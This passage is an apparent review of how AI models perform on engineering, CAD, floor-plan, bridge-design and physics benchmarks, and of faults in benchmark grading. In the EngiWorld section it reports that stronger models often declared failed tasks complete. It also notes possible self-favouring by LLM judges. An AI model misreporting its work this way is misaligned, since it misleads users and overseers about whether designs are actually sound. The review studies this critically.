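| Claude Fable 5.1 | Earlier | With tools | 0.843 |

BenchCAD warns against comparing scores from different harnesses. The harness can determine which programs a model may run, whether it sees an image of its part, how often it may try again and when it has to stop. A score therefore measures the model and the harness together. Fable 5.2 scored 0.754 on the standard harness and 0.835 on a different one, a gain of 0.081 from the change of harness alone. If a competitor scored 0.80 on the standard harness, the fair comparison would be with the 0.754, because both scores come from the same harness. Compared with the 0.835, the competitor would wrongly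 look worse than Fable 5.2.

The rise from 0.444 to 0.835 is much better evidence of progress, because both models ran in Claude Code. Stevenson attributes the rise to better geometric reasoning and to the ability to inspect, revise and rerun the work. But if the older model had the same tools, access to them can't explain the difference, and Fable 5.2 must have made better first drafts, used the tools better, or both.

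The version of the test affects scores even more than the harness does. Fable 5.1 scored 0.843 on the earlier version and Fable 5.2 scored 0.835 on the later one, so comparing the two scores directly would make it look as if nothing had improved in two months.

The method of scoring also limits what a high score means. BenchCAD describes version 1.0 as a set of 17,900 parts, which software marks by the overlap between the model's part and the correct one. It divides space into small cubes and counts the cubes that both parts fill, as a share of those that either part fills. Suppose a plate measures 100 by 50 by 10 mm and has a single 6 mm screw hole. A copy without the hole overlaps the original by

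49,717 / 50,000 = 99.4%

and yet no one could screw it down. Overlap cannot mark the wiring tasks in version 2.1, which need a different measure, but the example shows why a buyer should ask how a CAD score treats small features.

### Construction drawings for a house

Building plans are harder to mark automatically, because a set of drawings has to be complete and consistent across many sheets. In *AI Can Draw Blueprints Now*, the architect Stephen Gallagher (2026) gave 13 models rough sketches of a simple house and asked for a full set of construction drawings. Each model also received a set that Gallagher had drawn for another house, to show the expected standard. The models generated the drawings directly, without CAD software.

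The results ranged from a refusal by Claude Opus 3, a model from 2024, to a set of plans by Claude Opus 5.5 that Gallagher considers good enough for a building permit. No model from before September 2026 produced floor plans free of serious layout mistakes. Only Opus 5.5, which came out on 22 September, got the roof right, which has two different slopes.

Gallagher gave the models different amounts of feedback. The weakest got none, some others got a little, and Opus 5.5 got written comments and two rounds of redlines, the marked-up corrections a senior architect makes on a junior's drawings. Gallagher defends this as closer to real practice but admits that a test without feedback would be more rigorous.

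Opus 5.5 received the most feedback because its first draft was already the best, so its lead doesn't depend on the corrections. That draft had the overall shape of the roof right but had mistakes along the edges, which the model fixed after the redlines. The quality of its final version therefore does depend on the feedback, and the test cannot show how close the second-best model would have come with the same two rounds of feedback.

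The verdict also depends on one person, who drew the sketches, wrote the corrections and judged the results. No permit office reviewed the drawings. The ranking would be more convincing if a second architect judged the drawings without knowing which model made them, and an actual application would test the claim about the permit. The low drafting scores in CivilCADBench are less favourable evidence.

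### Floor plans from photographs

Andon Labs' *Blueprint-Bench 2* tests a simpler task and scores it with a formula instead of an architect's opinion. An agent draws a floor plan of an apartment from about 20 photographs, and does this for 50 apartments while keeping notes on what it has learned. On a scale where 0 is random guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 4 Carbon scores 0.586, the same as the human score. Gemini 4 Argon scores 0.544, Claude Opus 5.5 0.512 and GPT-6 Astra 0.497. When the test appeared in May 2026, the best model, GPT-5.5, scored 0.362.

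Half of the score measures how well the connections between rooms match. If an apartment has five connections and the plan shows four of them plus one that does not exist, the overlap is four out of six, or 67%. Most of the rest depends on the number of doors per room and similar counts. Finding the rooms is easier, and in May all the models already scored about 90% on the number of rooms.

Matching the human score is less impressive than it sounds, because people drew only 12 of the 50 apartments and a score of 0.586 is far from a perfect plan. The formula also does not measure room size, although the task asks for relative sizes, and a mirror image counts as correct even though a builder could not use it.

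### Legal bridges that collapse

In all these tests, a design can look right or pass a set of rules and still not work. *PolyBridgeBench* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how often that happens by giving six models 189 levels of Poly Bridge, a bridge-building video game. A model receives a picture of the scene, the permitted materials, the vehicles, the budget and the exact coordinates of the anchor points. It returns a complete bridge as a list of joints and the members (bars) that connect them.

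Software first checks the bridge against the rules. Every member must be short enough for its material and connect to an anchored structure, and the bridge must stay within budget and avoid blocked areas. If the bridge passes, the game simulates it, and the bridge succeeds if all the vehicles get across. The model has three attempts. It receives an error message if the bridge breaks a rule and four frames from the simulation if the crossing fails.

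The strict budget for each level comes from a bridge that a person built successfully. The loose budget is the same generous sum for every level. The table gives two percentages for each model: the levels on which it produced a valid bridge within three attempts, and the levels on which it produced a working one. "Repaired" is the percentage of levels on which a later bridge worked, counting only levels where a bridge failed in the simulation while the model still had an attempt left.

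| Model | Strict: valid | Strict: working | Strict: repaired | Loose: valid | Loose: working | Loose: repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88.4 | 50.8 | 22.0 | 97.9 | 81.5 | 50.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 37.0 | 24.9 | 5.9 | 96.3 | 84.7 | 33.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 49.7 | 14.8 | 3.5 | 79.9 | 46.0 | 37.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 40.7 | 7.4 | 0.0 | 66.1 | 33.9 | 25.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 29.1 | 6.3 | 6.7 | 41.8 | 18.5 | 28.0 |
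| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 61.4 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 92.1 | 12.2 | 10.8 |

The gap between valid and working bridges is clearest for Qwen3-VL-Plus, which, with a loose budget, produced a valid bridge on 174 levels but a working one on 23. Even Claude Sonnet 5, on its first attempt with a strict budget, produced 161 valid bridges, of which only 72 carried the traffic.

A simple frame illustrates how a bridge can obey the rules and still fail. Four bars joined at their corners by hinges form a square that folds flat when someone pushes it sideways. A diagonal bar divides the square into two triangles and makes it rigid. In general, a flat frame with j hinged joints needs at least

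2j − 3

bars to keep its shape, which is three for a triangle and five for a square. The square without its diagonal has four, yet each of its bars may have a legal length and a legal connection. Zhao and colleagues do not report how many of the bridges failed for this reason and how many because a member was too weak.

The failures are better evidence of difficulty designing under several constraints at once than of difficulty reading diagrams, since the models received the important coordinates as text. Forty of the levels combine requirements such as heavy loads, obstacles and restricted materials. With a strict budget, Claude Sonnet 5 solved six of these, Gemini 3 Flash solved two, and the other four models solved none.

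Zhao and colleagues also warn that an improvement over three attempts does not prove that a model can learn from a collapse. Their figures support this for most of the models. Gemini 3 Flash went from 15 solved levels to 47 under a strict budget, but at most four of the 32 extra levels came after a failed simulation. On the rest, it had only broken a rule and could read what was wrong in the error message. Claude Sonnet 5 is the exception, as it gained 24 levels, at least 20 of them by repairing a bridge that had failed.

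One plausible reason is that the error messages are much more specific than the pictures. An error message identifies a member that is too long, but four pictures of a falling bridge do not give the force in any member. A structural-analysis program would list those forces, and an engineer would look at them first. Zhao and colleagues did not vary the feedback, so their experiment cannot test this explanation.

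None of the six models is among the strongest of December 2026. A video game is a lenient test by professional standards, because a bridge passes if it survives a single crossing, even with no margin of safety.

### Why revision helps a designer more than a reader

Revision can turn a moderately reliable model into a reliable one, provided that something catches the bad drafts. Suppose that each draft is right with probability p, that an inspection catches a wrong draft with probability d, and that the model starts again whenever the inspection finds a fault. If the inspection never rejects a good draft, the share of accepted designs that are right is

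p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − d))

If half of the drafts are correct (p = 50%) and the inspection catches none of the wrong ones, 50% of the drafts that pass are correct. That share rises to 91% if the inspection catches 90% of the wrong drafts, and to 99% if it catches 99% of them.

The formula is optimistic because it assumes unlimited attempts, each with an independent chance of success. In PolyBridgeBench, where the simulator catches every bridge that fails, Claude Sonnet 5 got 38.1% of levels right on the first attempt. Three independent attempts would have raised this to 76%, but the actual figure after three attempts was 50.8%, because the failures were concentrated on levels that were hard for the model each time.

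Software can catch nearly all errors of many kinds in a circuit board design, because it has the exact list of connections and can compare every copper track with it. A reader of an existing schematic has no such list and can check a reading only against the figure itself. Neither a second look nor a simulation reliably exposes a misreading.

Some production tasks offer a better way to check the model's work. A model that rebuilds a part from a drawing can render its version from the same angle and compare the two pictures. A missing hole then appears as a difference between them, so the model does not have to notice it unprompted. AnotherWrapper describes the tool-assisted BenchCAD task as reconstruction "with visual verification". The check misses details hidden in the chosen view, so it needs at least as many views as the drawing has.

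Letting a model see its output even once can help it correct mistakes. Zieminski (2026), in *Claude Fable 5.2 for Designers*, tested the model on posters, icons and charts, which it produced by writing coordinates without seeing the picture. Sending back a single screenshot was enough to fix most of the faults. This is one designer's impression, without a count of errors, but the method takes very little effort to try.

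An inspection catches only the faults it checks for. In *home hardware part one*, the blogger jessfraz describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, placed a board's connectors backwards. When jessfraz pointed this out, Codex corrected them and added geometry tests that reject the old positions. Codex had also planned a display cable that could not reach its socket, and found this out only when jessfraz asked how the display connected.

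## Complete engineering assignments

Claude Fable 5.2 designed its electronics prototypes from short written requests, but an engineer who joins a building or infrastructure project usually inherits a large folder of drawings, spreadsheets, building codes and correspondence, and must first work out which documents still apply. *Physical-Engineering's Last Exam* (PLE), published by Google in October 2026 (Han, Zhuang and colleagues), tests AI agents on folders like these. Its 30 mechanical, 27 electrical, 18 civil and 10 structural tasks average 61 files each, and some of the files are outdated revisions or irrelevant. The agents have up to six hours, without internet access, to produce finished documents such as a calculation workbook, a drawing or a 3D model.

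### An equipment hall with 128 cabinets

One task starts from a 3D model of a hall that holds 128 equipment cabinets but has nothing overhead. The agent also receives floor plans, schematics, design codes and equipment schedules (tables of the equipment and its sizes). It has to route cable trays, busways (enclosed metal bars that carry large currents), chilled-water pipes and fire sprinklers through the ceiling space. Every row of cabinets and every cooling unit needs a connection, and nothing may collide. The codes set minimum clearances for the sprinklers and electrical equipment, and the routes should be as short as practical.

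The plans give positions, the schedules give sizes, and a section, which shows the hall as if cut open vertically, gives heights. Some of the sheets conflict, so the agent also has to reconcile them.

A model could read every number correctly and still spoil the layout by misinterpreting a drawing convention. Suppose the section places a chilled-water pipe 300 mm in diameter at a height of 3.50 m, and the underside of a cable tray is at 3.70 m. If the pipe's height refers to its centre, the pipe reaches up to 3.65 m and clears the tray by 50 mm. A model that takes 3.50 m as the height of the pipe's underside will draw a pipe that reaches 3.80 m and runs through the tray. It would then score 0% on the whole task, because the grading software gives that score to any layout with a collision or an unconnected row.

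### Two kinds of task

Practising engineers from Mercor, a company that recruits professionals to write and check AI tests, wrote 44 of the tasks from start to finish. In one of these tasks, the agent has to check a cost estimate before it goes to a surety broker, who arranges a financial guarantee for the work. The agent must compare the quantities in a spreadsheet with three drainage sheets from a nine-sheet set of plans, correct the subtotal and write a memo for an engineer to sign.

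Claude Opus 5.5 acts as the judge, grading responses to these expert-written tasks against a list of yes-or-no criteria, 21 per task on average. The criteria are weighted, so in the drainage example the correct subtotal of $1,303,717.70 counts ten times as much as a point of presentation. A response with a wrong answer can still earn much of the credit. If a list had one criterion of weight 10 and ten of weight 1, a memo with the wrong subtotal and perfect presentation would get 50%.

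Engineers and AI agents produced the other 41 tasks together. For each one, an engineer described a job, and an agent running Claude Opus 5 collected real source documents and wrote the task, a reference solution and the grading software. Mercor's engineers then checked the result. These tasks are closer to design work. They require about five files instead of one, and their folders contain CAD models and schematics as well as documents.

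For 37 of the co-authored tasks, the score is

s = 0.4p + 0.6GO′

where p is the proportion of constraints that the design meets. G is 1 if the design meets every hard constraint, meaning every requirement of safety or feasibility, and 0 if it misses even one. The soft constraints concern documentation and conventions. O′ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how good the design is, for example how cheap.

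For a cost, the software first calculates O, the lowest cost that any compliant design could possibly have divided by the cost of the agent's design. It then rescales O so that a compliant design without any optimisation, the "naive" design, gets no credit:

O′ = (O − O_naive) / (1 − O_naive)

Suppose no compliant design can cost less than $90,000 and the naive design costs $180,000, so O_naive is 0.5. An agent's $120,000 design has an O of 0.75 and an O′ of 0.25/0.5 = 0.5. A design that costs more than the naive one gets an O′ of 0.

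A design that meets 91% of its constraints scores 0.4 · 0.91 = 0.364 if it fails one hard constraint. If it fails only soft constraints and O′ is 0.5, it scores 0.364 + 0.3 = 0.664.

The penalty for an unsafe design is therefore large only if the design is otherwise well optimised. A naive design that meets every constraint scores 0.40, barely more than the 0.364 of the unusable one. An average score near 40% could come from designs that are safe but expensive or from designs that no one could build, so the proportion of designs that meet every hard constraint is more informative.

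### Scores by model and discipline

Han and colleagues tested 14 models, most in seven harnesses, and ran every task three times. The table shows each model's score in its best harness.

| Model | Harness | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Code | 50.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Codex | 48.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Antigravity | 45.2 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Claude Code | 43.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Antigravity | 42.6 |
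| Claude Fable 5 | Claude Code | 34.9 |
| Grok 4.7 | Grok Build | 32.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Claude Code | 28.2 |
| GLM 5.2 | Codex | 25.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Hermes | 14.2 |

Four older or smaller models scored below 7%. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 82.3% of the textbook problems in CircuitReason-1k, so success with coursework is a poor predictor of success with a project folder. Gemini 4 Argon scored three times as high, which shows how quickly results on such work can change.

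The top two models have close scores. GPT-6 Astra ran only in Codex, where Claude Opus 5.5 scored 49.3%, one point more than Astra. Astra cost $9.15 per task, compared with $17.18 for Opus 5.5 in Claude Code. The choice of harness made less difference than on BenchCAD, and Opus 5.5 scored between 47.3% and 50.6% across all seven harnesses.

In Claude Code, Opus 5.5 averaged 69.9% on civil engineering tasks, 50.7% on electrical, 46.6% on structural and 40.5% on mechanical. The tasks in each discipline differ in more than subject. For example, all ten structural tasks are co-authored, and the model scored slightly lower on co-authored tasks (48.0%) than on expert-authored ones (53.1%).

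Scores on individual tasks varied much more. Opus 5.5 scored above 90% on seven tasks and below 50% on 48, and scored zero on two in every run. The average over all 85 tasks was stable, at 52.0%, 49.3% and 50.6% in the three runs. But on a single task, the best and worst of three runs in the same harness differed by 15.4 points on average, and by 30 points or more in about one case in six. A firm that tries a model once on one past project therefore learns little about how the model will do on the next one.

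Some coverage of the test gives 48.3% as the top score. *91% ≈ 0%？*, an article from the Chinese technology outlet 雷峰网, reports this as the score of Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code on the 56 tasks that Google keeps hidden. The model's 50.6% covers those tasks and the 29 intended for public release. If both figures come from the same runs, the model scored about 55% on the public tasks, so results on those tasks alone would be several points too high. GPT-6 Astra also scored 48.3%, but on all 85 tasks, and the match is a coincidence.

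### Most constraints met, most designs unusable

On the co-authored tasks, the items that Claude Opus 5.5 delivered in Claude Code met 91% of their constraints on average, but only 41.3% of the items met every hard constraint. The other 58.7% were unsafe or infeasible by the test's standard. The model scored zero in only 11 of its 255 runs, so it almost always delivered files containing a good deal of correct work. A complete set of schedules and drawings is therefore weak evidence that the design is sound.

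雷峰网 attributes the gap to constraints that depend on one another. A narrower cooling pipe costs less, for example, but it resists the flow more, so the system may need a stronger pump that cancels out the saving. Similarly, suppose a cable loses 2.8% of its voltage over 70 m and the limit is 3%. Moving its tray around a pipe adds 8 m and raises the loss to 3.1%, so an agent that moves the tray has to check the voltage again.

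Such dependencies make design harder, but the two percentages do not show that they caused the failures. If a model met each constraint 91% of the time and its errors were independent, it would meet all of nine hard constraints 43% of the time and all of ten 39% of the time. The tasks have about 30 constraints on average, and Han and colleagues do not report how many are hard, so independent errors could explain the whole gap. A researcher could test this by checking whether earlier drafts had met the constraints that the final design failed.

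Han and colleagues regard combining safety with low cost as the main difficulty, and a rough calculation suggests that both matter. Opus 5.5 scored 48 points on co-authored tasks, about 36 of which came from meeting 91% of the constraints. The remaining 12 points imply an average O′ of about 0.47 for the items that passed every hard constraint. If every item had passed with the same quality, the score would have risen only to about 64%. These figures are approximate because four of the tasks use other scoring rules.

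### What the low scores depend on

The co-authored tasks are hard by design. An agent running Claude Opus 5 attempted each one, usually three times. If its average score was too high, the agent that created the task studied the attempts and made the task harder. Mercor's engineers then made some tasks even harder. The scores therefore do not estimate how much ordinary engineering work a model can do. The procedure may also disadvantage Opus 5 relative to other models, because it removed tasks that Opus 5 found easy.

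Opus 5.5 also got only 53.1% on the expert-authored tasks, which were not selected this way, so the selection does not fully explain the low scores. Engineering may be harder for the model than office work. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* lists a score of 73.5% for Opus 5.5 on long assignments in banking, law and consulting. The comparison is rough because the experts in each field may have aimed for different levels of difficulty.

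Han and colleagues report no scores for human engineers, which makes 50.6% hard to interpret. Even an excellent engineer might score well below 100%, because a design gets full marks for cost only if it reaches a calculated minimum that may be unattainable in practice. The 41.3% is easier to interpret, because a competent engineer would expect a finished design to meet every safety and feasibility requirement. This assumes the grading software applies those requirements correctly.

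The LLM judge is a smaller concern. The judge is Claude Opus 5.5, which also grades its own answers. When Gemini 4 Argon replaced it as judge, Gemini's score on the expert-authored tasks rose by 3.6 points and Opus 5.5's by 1.3, so each judge may slightly favour its own answers. The difference of 2.3 points comes to little more than one point over all 85 tasks. That is far less than the gap between these two models, but a similar bias could determine whether Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra ranks higher. Han and colleagues compared the judge only with other models, not with engineers.

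PLE's main weakness in showing where models fail is that it does not separate errors in reading drawings from other errors. In the equipment hall, a pipe may be in the wrong place because the agent misread the plan, used an outdated schedule or found no free route. For co-authored tasks, the agent must list the requirements it applied, with the clause and value for each, and the software checks this list. Publishing the results of these checks separately would show how often an agent had used the wrong rule. Measuring the effect of the drawings alone would require a text control.

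Han and colleagues' results do not include GPT-6.2, Gemini 4 Carbon or Claude Fable 5.2. In late November, *Evaluating agents on the Hub* (Rogge, 2026) described a rerun with six open models, including Tencent's Hy4 and the smaller Inkling-2-Mini. It ran entirely on the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, so outsiders can now repeat the test without a powerful computer of their own. The rerun does not show how the newest proprietary models would do.

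### Work in 26 engineering programs

*EngiWorld*, published in October 2026, is a second large test and avoids some of PLE's weaknesses. Gao, Qu and colleagues (2026) drew its 1,301 tasks from sources such as user guides, forums and textbooks, and did not keep making them harder until a model failed. The tasks use 26 professional programs, including AutoCAD, SolidWorks, Revit and KiCad. Software marks every task by reopening the delivered files and measuring them. Most tasks are pass or fail. If the task is to improve a design, the score depends on the design's quality, but a design that breaks any constraint gets zero.

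Gao and colleagues ran seven models on 306 of the tasks. Claude Opus 5 scored 44.7 out of 100, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.6, and the other five scored between 16.7 and 26.3. Newer models have replaced both leaders. On 129 of the tasks, no model scored any points.

The last column of the table gives the agents' score on each type of task as a percentage of their score on ordinary tasks in the same program, across all seven models.

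| Type of task | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Score kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work in one given program | 50.3 | 44.6 | 100 |
| Build a model from drawings | 66.7 | 50.0 | 68 |
| Improve a design | 32.8 | 36.4 | 64 |
| Choose a suitable program | 25.0 | 17.9 | 30 |
| Work through several programs in order | 8.3 | 4.2 | 11 |
| Start with no engineering program installed | 50.0 | 40.0 | – |

After Gao and colleagues adjusted for the programs each task used, agents scored about a third lower when they worked from drawings than from written requirements. Without this adjustment, drawings might seem to make the work easier, because the tasks with drawings mostly use programs that agents handle well. Some of the loss may come from the tasks themselves, since those with written requirements also involve different objects.

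How the agent receives the drawing can also affect its results. When GPT-5.6 Sol worked with a mouse and keyboard, it solved 15.0% of the drawing tasks if it had to find and open the drawing itself, and 31.7% if the drawing was part of the message. The difference was small when it worked through typed commands. Attaching the drawing takes the user little effort, but the model then failed five tasks that it had solved when it had to find the drawing itself.

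Letting agents look at pictures of their own work gave mixed results. On tasks without a drawing, it raised Gemini 3.7 Flash's score from 33.3 to 36.6 but lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's from 48.1 to 41.5 and Kimi K3's from 31.5 to 26.5. An agent has to measure the 3D model to check its dimensions, because a picture does not show whether, for example, a hole is exactly 12 mm deep. Seeing a picture can also lead an agent to change a part that was already correct.

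Agents succeeded in only 6 of the 168 runs in which they had to pass a design through several programs. Four designs appear in two versions, and comparing them helps to explain the failures. In the first version, the agent has to use KiCad, OpenSCAD, FreeCAD and Blender in that order and deliver 18 files. All 28 runs failed. In the second, the agent may use any software and delivers one file with the finished assembly, and 13 of 28 runs succeeded.

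Some of the failures in the first version were formalities, such as a required log that was 478 bytes long when the minimum was 500. Some transfers between programs also went wrong in ways that would matter on a real project. In a separate task, importing a drawing changed its scale, and the agent never managed to analyse the distorted part. The 6 in 168 result therefore understates how well the models can design, but not how often they would fail to deliver a usable set of files without help.

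There was also a failure of convention. An agent had to pull on the end of a bar with a force of about 1 kN, and it entered a pressure of 11.111 MPa instead. Over an end face of 30 by 3 mm, the two are equal:

11.111 N/mm² · 90 mm² ≈ 1,000 N

The task required a force or a displacement, so the software marked the run as failed even though the load had the right size.

The results for improving a design resemble PLE's. Of 231 runs, 169 scored zero, mostly because the design broke a constraint, and only nine got full marks.

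The stronger models also tended to report the task complete when they had failed. This happened in 87% of GPT-5.6 Sol's failed runs and 74% of Claude Opus 5's. In one such run, GPT-5.6 Sol left 3.7 mm³ of material in a hole that had to be clear to within 0.1 mm³. Weaker models more often ran out of permitted steps. Users can easily see that an agent has stopped halfway, but they have to measure the finished part to find a blocked hole.

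## When the test is wrong

EngiWorld's software marked one design as failed because the agent had entered a pressure where the task called for a force, although both gave the same load. Whether the model or the test was at fault is debatable, and many published scores depend on similar grading decisions. Some of these decisions make models look worse than they are, while others give credit for answers reached without using the figure.

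### Six physics tests, marked again

The largest recent check of this kind covers physics problems without figures. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists, mostly from Yale, review six tests. For four of the tests, PhD students reviewed 250 questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed in every attempt. The students saw the question, the reference answer, the model's answer and a preliminary AI review. For the other two tests, CMT-Benchmark (the theory of solids and liquids) and CritPt (research-level problems), specialists reviewed questions whether or not the model had failed them, covering all 50 in CMT-Benchmark and 56 of the 70 in CritPt.

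The table shows the faults they found and GPT-5.6 Sol's average score before and after the corrections, with the number of questions in brackets.

| Test | Faulty question or reference | Marker error | Model error | Score before (%) | Score after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 13 | 40 | 3 | 26.5 (100) | 90.2 (87) |
| PRISM-Physics | 26 | 48 | 0 | 13.0 (100) | 94.6 (74) |
| UGPhysics | 18 | 3 | 1 | 83.0 (100) | 92.1 (82) |
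| HLE-Physics | 86 | 4 | 8 | 47.3 (202) | 78.7 (116) |
| CMT-Benchmark | 30 | – | 2 | 61.0 (50) | 87.2 (49) |
| CritPt | 21 | – | 5 | 32.3 (70) | 87.5 (54) |

Most marking errors came from software that failed to recognise equivalent formulas. One PHYBench problem asks for the tension in a rope around three balls of weight P with a fourth ball on top. GPT-5.6 Sol answered P/(3√6), and the reference answer was √6·P/18. The two are equal, but the software gave the model's answer a score of zero.

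In other cases the reference answer was wrong. A UGPhysics question asks whether a lightly damped spring can return to its rest position sooner than a critically damped one. The reference answer is no, but the lightly damped spring can get there sooner, although it then overshoots. The question's writer may have meant settling without overshoot, but the question doesn't specify that.

Some questions had no single answer because they left out a convention or a fact. One CritPt problem asked for the energy of a magnetic system without stating whether its formula used Pauli matrices or spin operators, which are half as large. The formula multiplied them in pairs, so the two conventions give energies that differ by a factor of four. A PRISM-Physics question asked for an electron's time of flight and offered three options, but gave no distance or speed.

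Two students reviewed 196 of the 250 failures and agreed on the cause in 140. Of the 56 disagreements, 34 were about whether the question or the marker was at fault, which doesn't affect the number of failures attributed to the model. The other 22 were about whether the model was at fault. A third review settled each case. Even if all 22 had been attributed to the model, it would have been at fault in at most 34 of the 250 failures (14%), instead of the published 12 (5%).

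### The effect of dropping questions

The size of the improvement is less certain than its direction. In the four tests that students reviewed, Ansari and colleagues removed the faulty questions, and removing questions that a model has failed raises its score automatically. GPT-5.6 Sol's original 47.3% on HLE-Physics amounts to about 95.5 correct answers out of 202. If none of these were among the 86 removed questions, the removal alone would raise the score to

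95.5 / 116 = 82.3%

This is more than the published 78.7%, so the removal could account for the entire rise.

Removing faulty questions is reasonable, but the students looked for them only among the model's failures. Suppose a model passes 60 of 100 questions, and a quarter of those it passes and a quarter of those it fails are faulty. Removing all 25 faulty questions leaves 45 passes out of 75, which is still 60%. Removing only the ten among the failures leaves 60 passes out of 90, or 67%. Ansari and colleagues reply that the model had often solved a removed question correctly and failed only because the reference answer was wrong. Repairing those questions would therefore also have raised the score, but Ansari and colleagues did not measure by how much.

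CMT-Benchmark provides stronger evidence. Experts checked every question, repaired 29 and removed only one. The same LLM judge marked the answers before and after these changes, and the score still rose from 61.0% to 87.2%.

On CritPt, most of the jump came before any questions were repaired. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 82.6% on the original wording of the 56 reviewed questions when Ansari and colleagues marked its answers. The official answers are not public, so the reviewers derived their own and were free to use AI tools. A reviewer who relied on a model could repeat its mistake and then mark it as correct. However, Anthropic's separate correction of CritPt led to a similar score, 88.4% for Claude Fable 5.1.

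### Faults in tests with images

These fault rates do not carry over to diagram problems. Ansari and colleagues left out 28 HLE-Physics questions with images and 549 PRISM-Physics questions that depend on them. A figure adds ways for a test to go wrong, such as a crop that cuts off a label, but many questions about plots have short numerical answers, which are easy to mark.

How often the marker errs seems to depend on the type of answer. *What Does Your Short-Answer VQA Score Actually Measure?* (2026) re-examined answers that official software had marked wrong, taken from four open models. On ST-VQA, which asks about text in photographs, 28% to 48% of these answers were acceptable, compared with at most 4% on the chart test ChartQA-Machine.

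Wrong reference answers are harder to find automatically. In *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026), Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues ran three small models on MMStar, a set of 1,500 multiple-choice questions about images. On 134 questions (8.9%), all the readable answers agreed with each other but not with the answer key. A person still has to check these questions, because models often share mistakes. When two of the models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 64% to 74% of the time, whereas unrelated errors would have matched about 27% of the time.

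Other image tests also contain faults, but their overall rates are unknown. *ASTERISM* (2026), an audit of questions about several images, includes a question that asks for a founding year. The official software rejected the year alone because it required the full date. The corrections in *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026), a test on long documents, cover only questions that one strong system had failed, so they are one-sided in the same way as the HLE-Physics review.

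None of these audits covers circuits or engineering drawings. The clearest evidence of faulty answer keys in those areas comes from CircuitSense, where Xiao and colleagues had to correct reference answers before reusing the generated problems.

### When every agent fails the same task

*Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (Trashchenkov, 2026) used shared failures to look for faulty tasks. The June 2026 benchmark has 41 kinds of task in electric power engineering, such as calculating fault currents and scheduling generators. The agents receive data instead of figures, and software checks their solutions by recalculating the physics. If every agent fails a task in the same way, Trashchenkov inspects the task and the marking software before blaming the agents.

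This uncovered an error in the benchmark's physics. In one task, an agent must locate a fault on a power line from indicators that register the fault current. Suppose a line runs from a substation past indicators A, B and C, and the fault lies between B and C. The current flows past A and B into the fault, so only those two indicators respond. The software wrongly modelled the indicator at the far end of the faulty section as responding too. If only A and B responded, it would therefore place the fault between A and B.

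Three agents, running GPT-5.5, Composer 2.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, chose the section that matched the indicators and the customer complaints, but the marking software marked all three wrong. The benchmark's self-check had missed the error because its reference solver used the same faulty function as the marking software. A circuit simulator fails in much the same way when it confirms a solution based on a misread circuit.

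When all the agents fail a task, that is only a reason to check the task for errors. All three also failed a storage-scheduling task in the same way, but Trashchenkov found nothing wrong with it. The method works best when the agents solve nearly everything else, as they did here. On a test as hard as PLE, every model may fail many of the same tasks simply because they are difficult.

### Answers without the figure

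A test of diagram reading can also overstate ability, because a model may answer from the wording, from general knowledge or by guessing. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) measured this by giving four models from 2025 the questions from six image and video tests without the images. On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of the accuracy they had with the images.

Part of that is luck. *Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026) corrects for it with the formula

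(b − c) / (a − c)

where a is the accuracy with the image, b the accuracy without it, and c the accuracy expected from guessing. On MMMU-Pro, the general figure test that developers used to quote, GPT-5.1 scored 76.0% with images and 47.9% without. The uncorrected share is 63%. With four options per question, guessing gives 25%, and the corrected share is 22.9/51.0, or 45%. This is still a lot for a test whose makers had filtered out questions that text-only models could solve.

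Asadi and colleagues then removed every MMMU-Pro question that at least one of three models had answered correctly without the image, which left 428 of 1,730 questions. The removed 75% overestimates the share of questions that do not need their figure, because three models guessing independently among four options would eliminate 58% by luck (1 − 0.75³). On the remaining questions, GPT-5.1's score with images fell to 67.1%.

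A model may also lose little accuracy without the figure because it could not read the figure in the first place. *Lost in Perception* (Jaiswal, Uppalapati and colleagues, 2026) tested for this by adding a text control, a correct description of the figure written by a person. The table gives the average accuracy, in percent, of Gemini 2.5 Flash and four open models, all since replaced.

| Test | Question only | With the figure | With a correct description instead |
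|---|---|---|---|
| PhysReason | 28.6 | 28.7 | 39.0 |
| PhysUniBench | 33.9 | 35.4 | 37.4 |
| SeePhys | 22.9 | 26.9 | 31.6 |
| Geometry3K | 13.1 | 46.9 | 73.2 |

The third column for PhysReason shows that its figures contain useful information that the models failed to extract, although the first two columns alone suggest that the figures are irrelevant. Some of the gain may also come from help with the physics, if the descriptions named the governing principles as well as the contents of the figure. On Geometry3K, most questions clearly need the figure.

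Newer models depend more clearly on the image in some tests. *Science Edge Evaluation* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave 28 models, including Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra, 1,116 questions about spectra, microscope images and other laboratory data. Every model did worse without the images, by 14.5 percentage points on average. Only 9.2% of the responses without images noted the missing evidence and withheld an answer, though the prompt asked for an answer, which probably lowered that share. Even so, a user whose upload fails may get a confident answer about a figure the model never received.

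Repeating the test helps distinguish lucky guesses from answers inferred from the wording. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra 522 tasks about images and other media, with the media removed, and had it attempt each task three times. Astra passed 67 tasks at least once but only four every time. One question mentioned rescue workers clearing a muddy channel. Astra correctly inferred a flood or mudflow, then described uprooted trees and broken logs as if it had seen them.

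### Problems that a model may have seen

Testing a model without the figure does not rule out contamination. The checks in CircuitReason-1k ensure that its questions need their figures, but the problems come from published books with solutions, so a model may recognise a circuit from its training data. Akbari and colleagues generated new circuits for CircuitSense partly for this reason.

There is some indirect evidence of memorisation. Asadi and colleagues found that just naming a test in the prompt raised the models' accuracy significantly. They suggest the models had learned patterns from the public training questions and leaked test questions.

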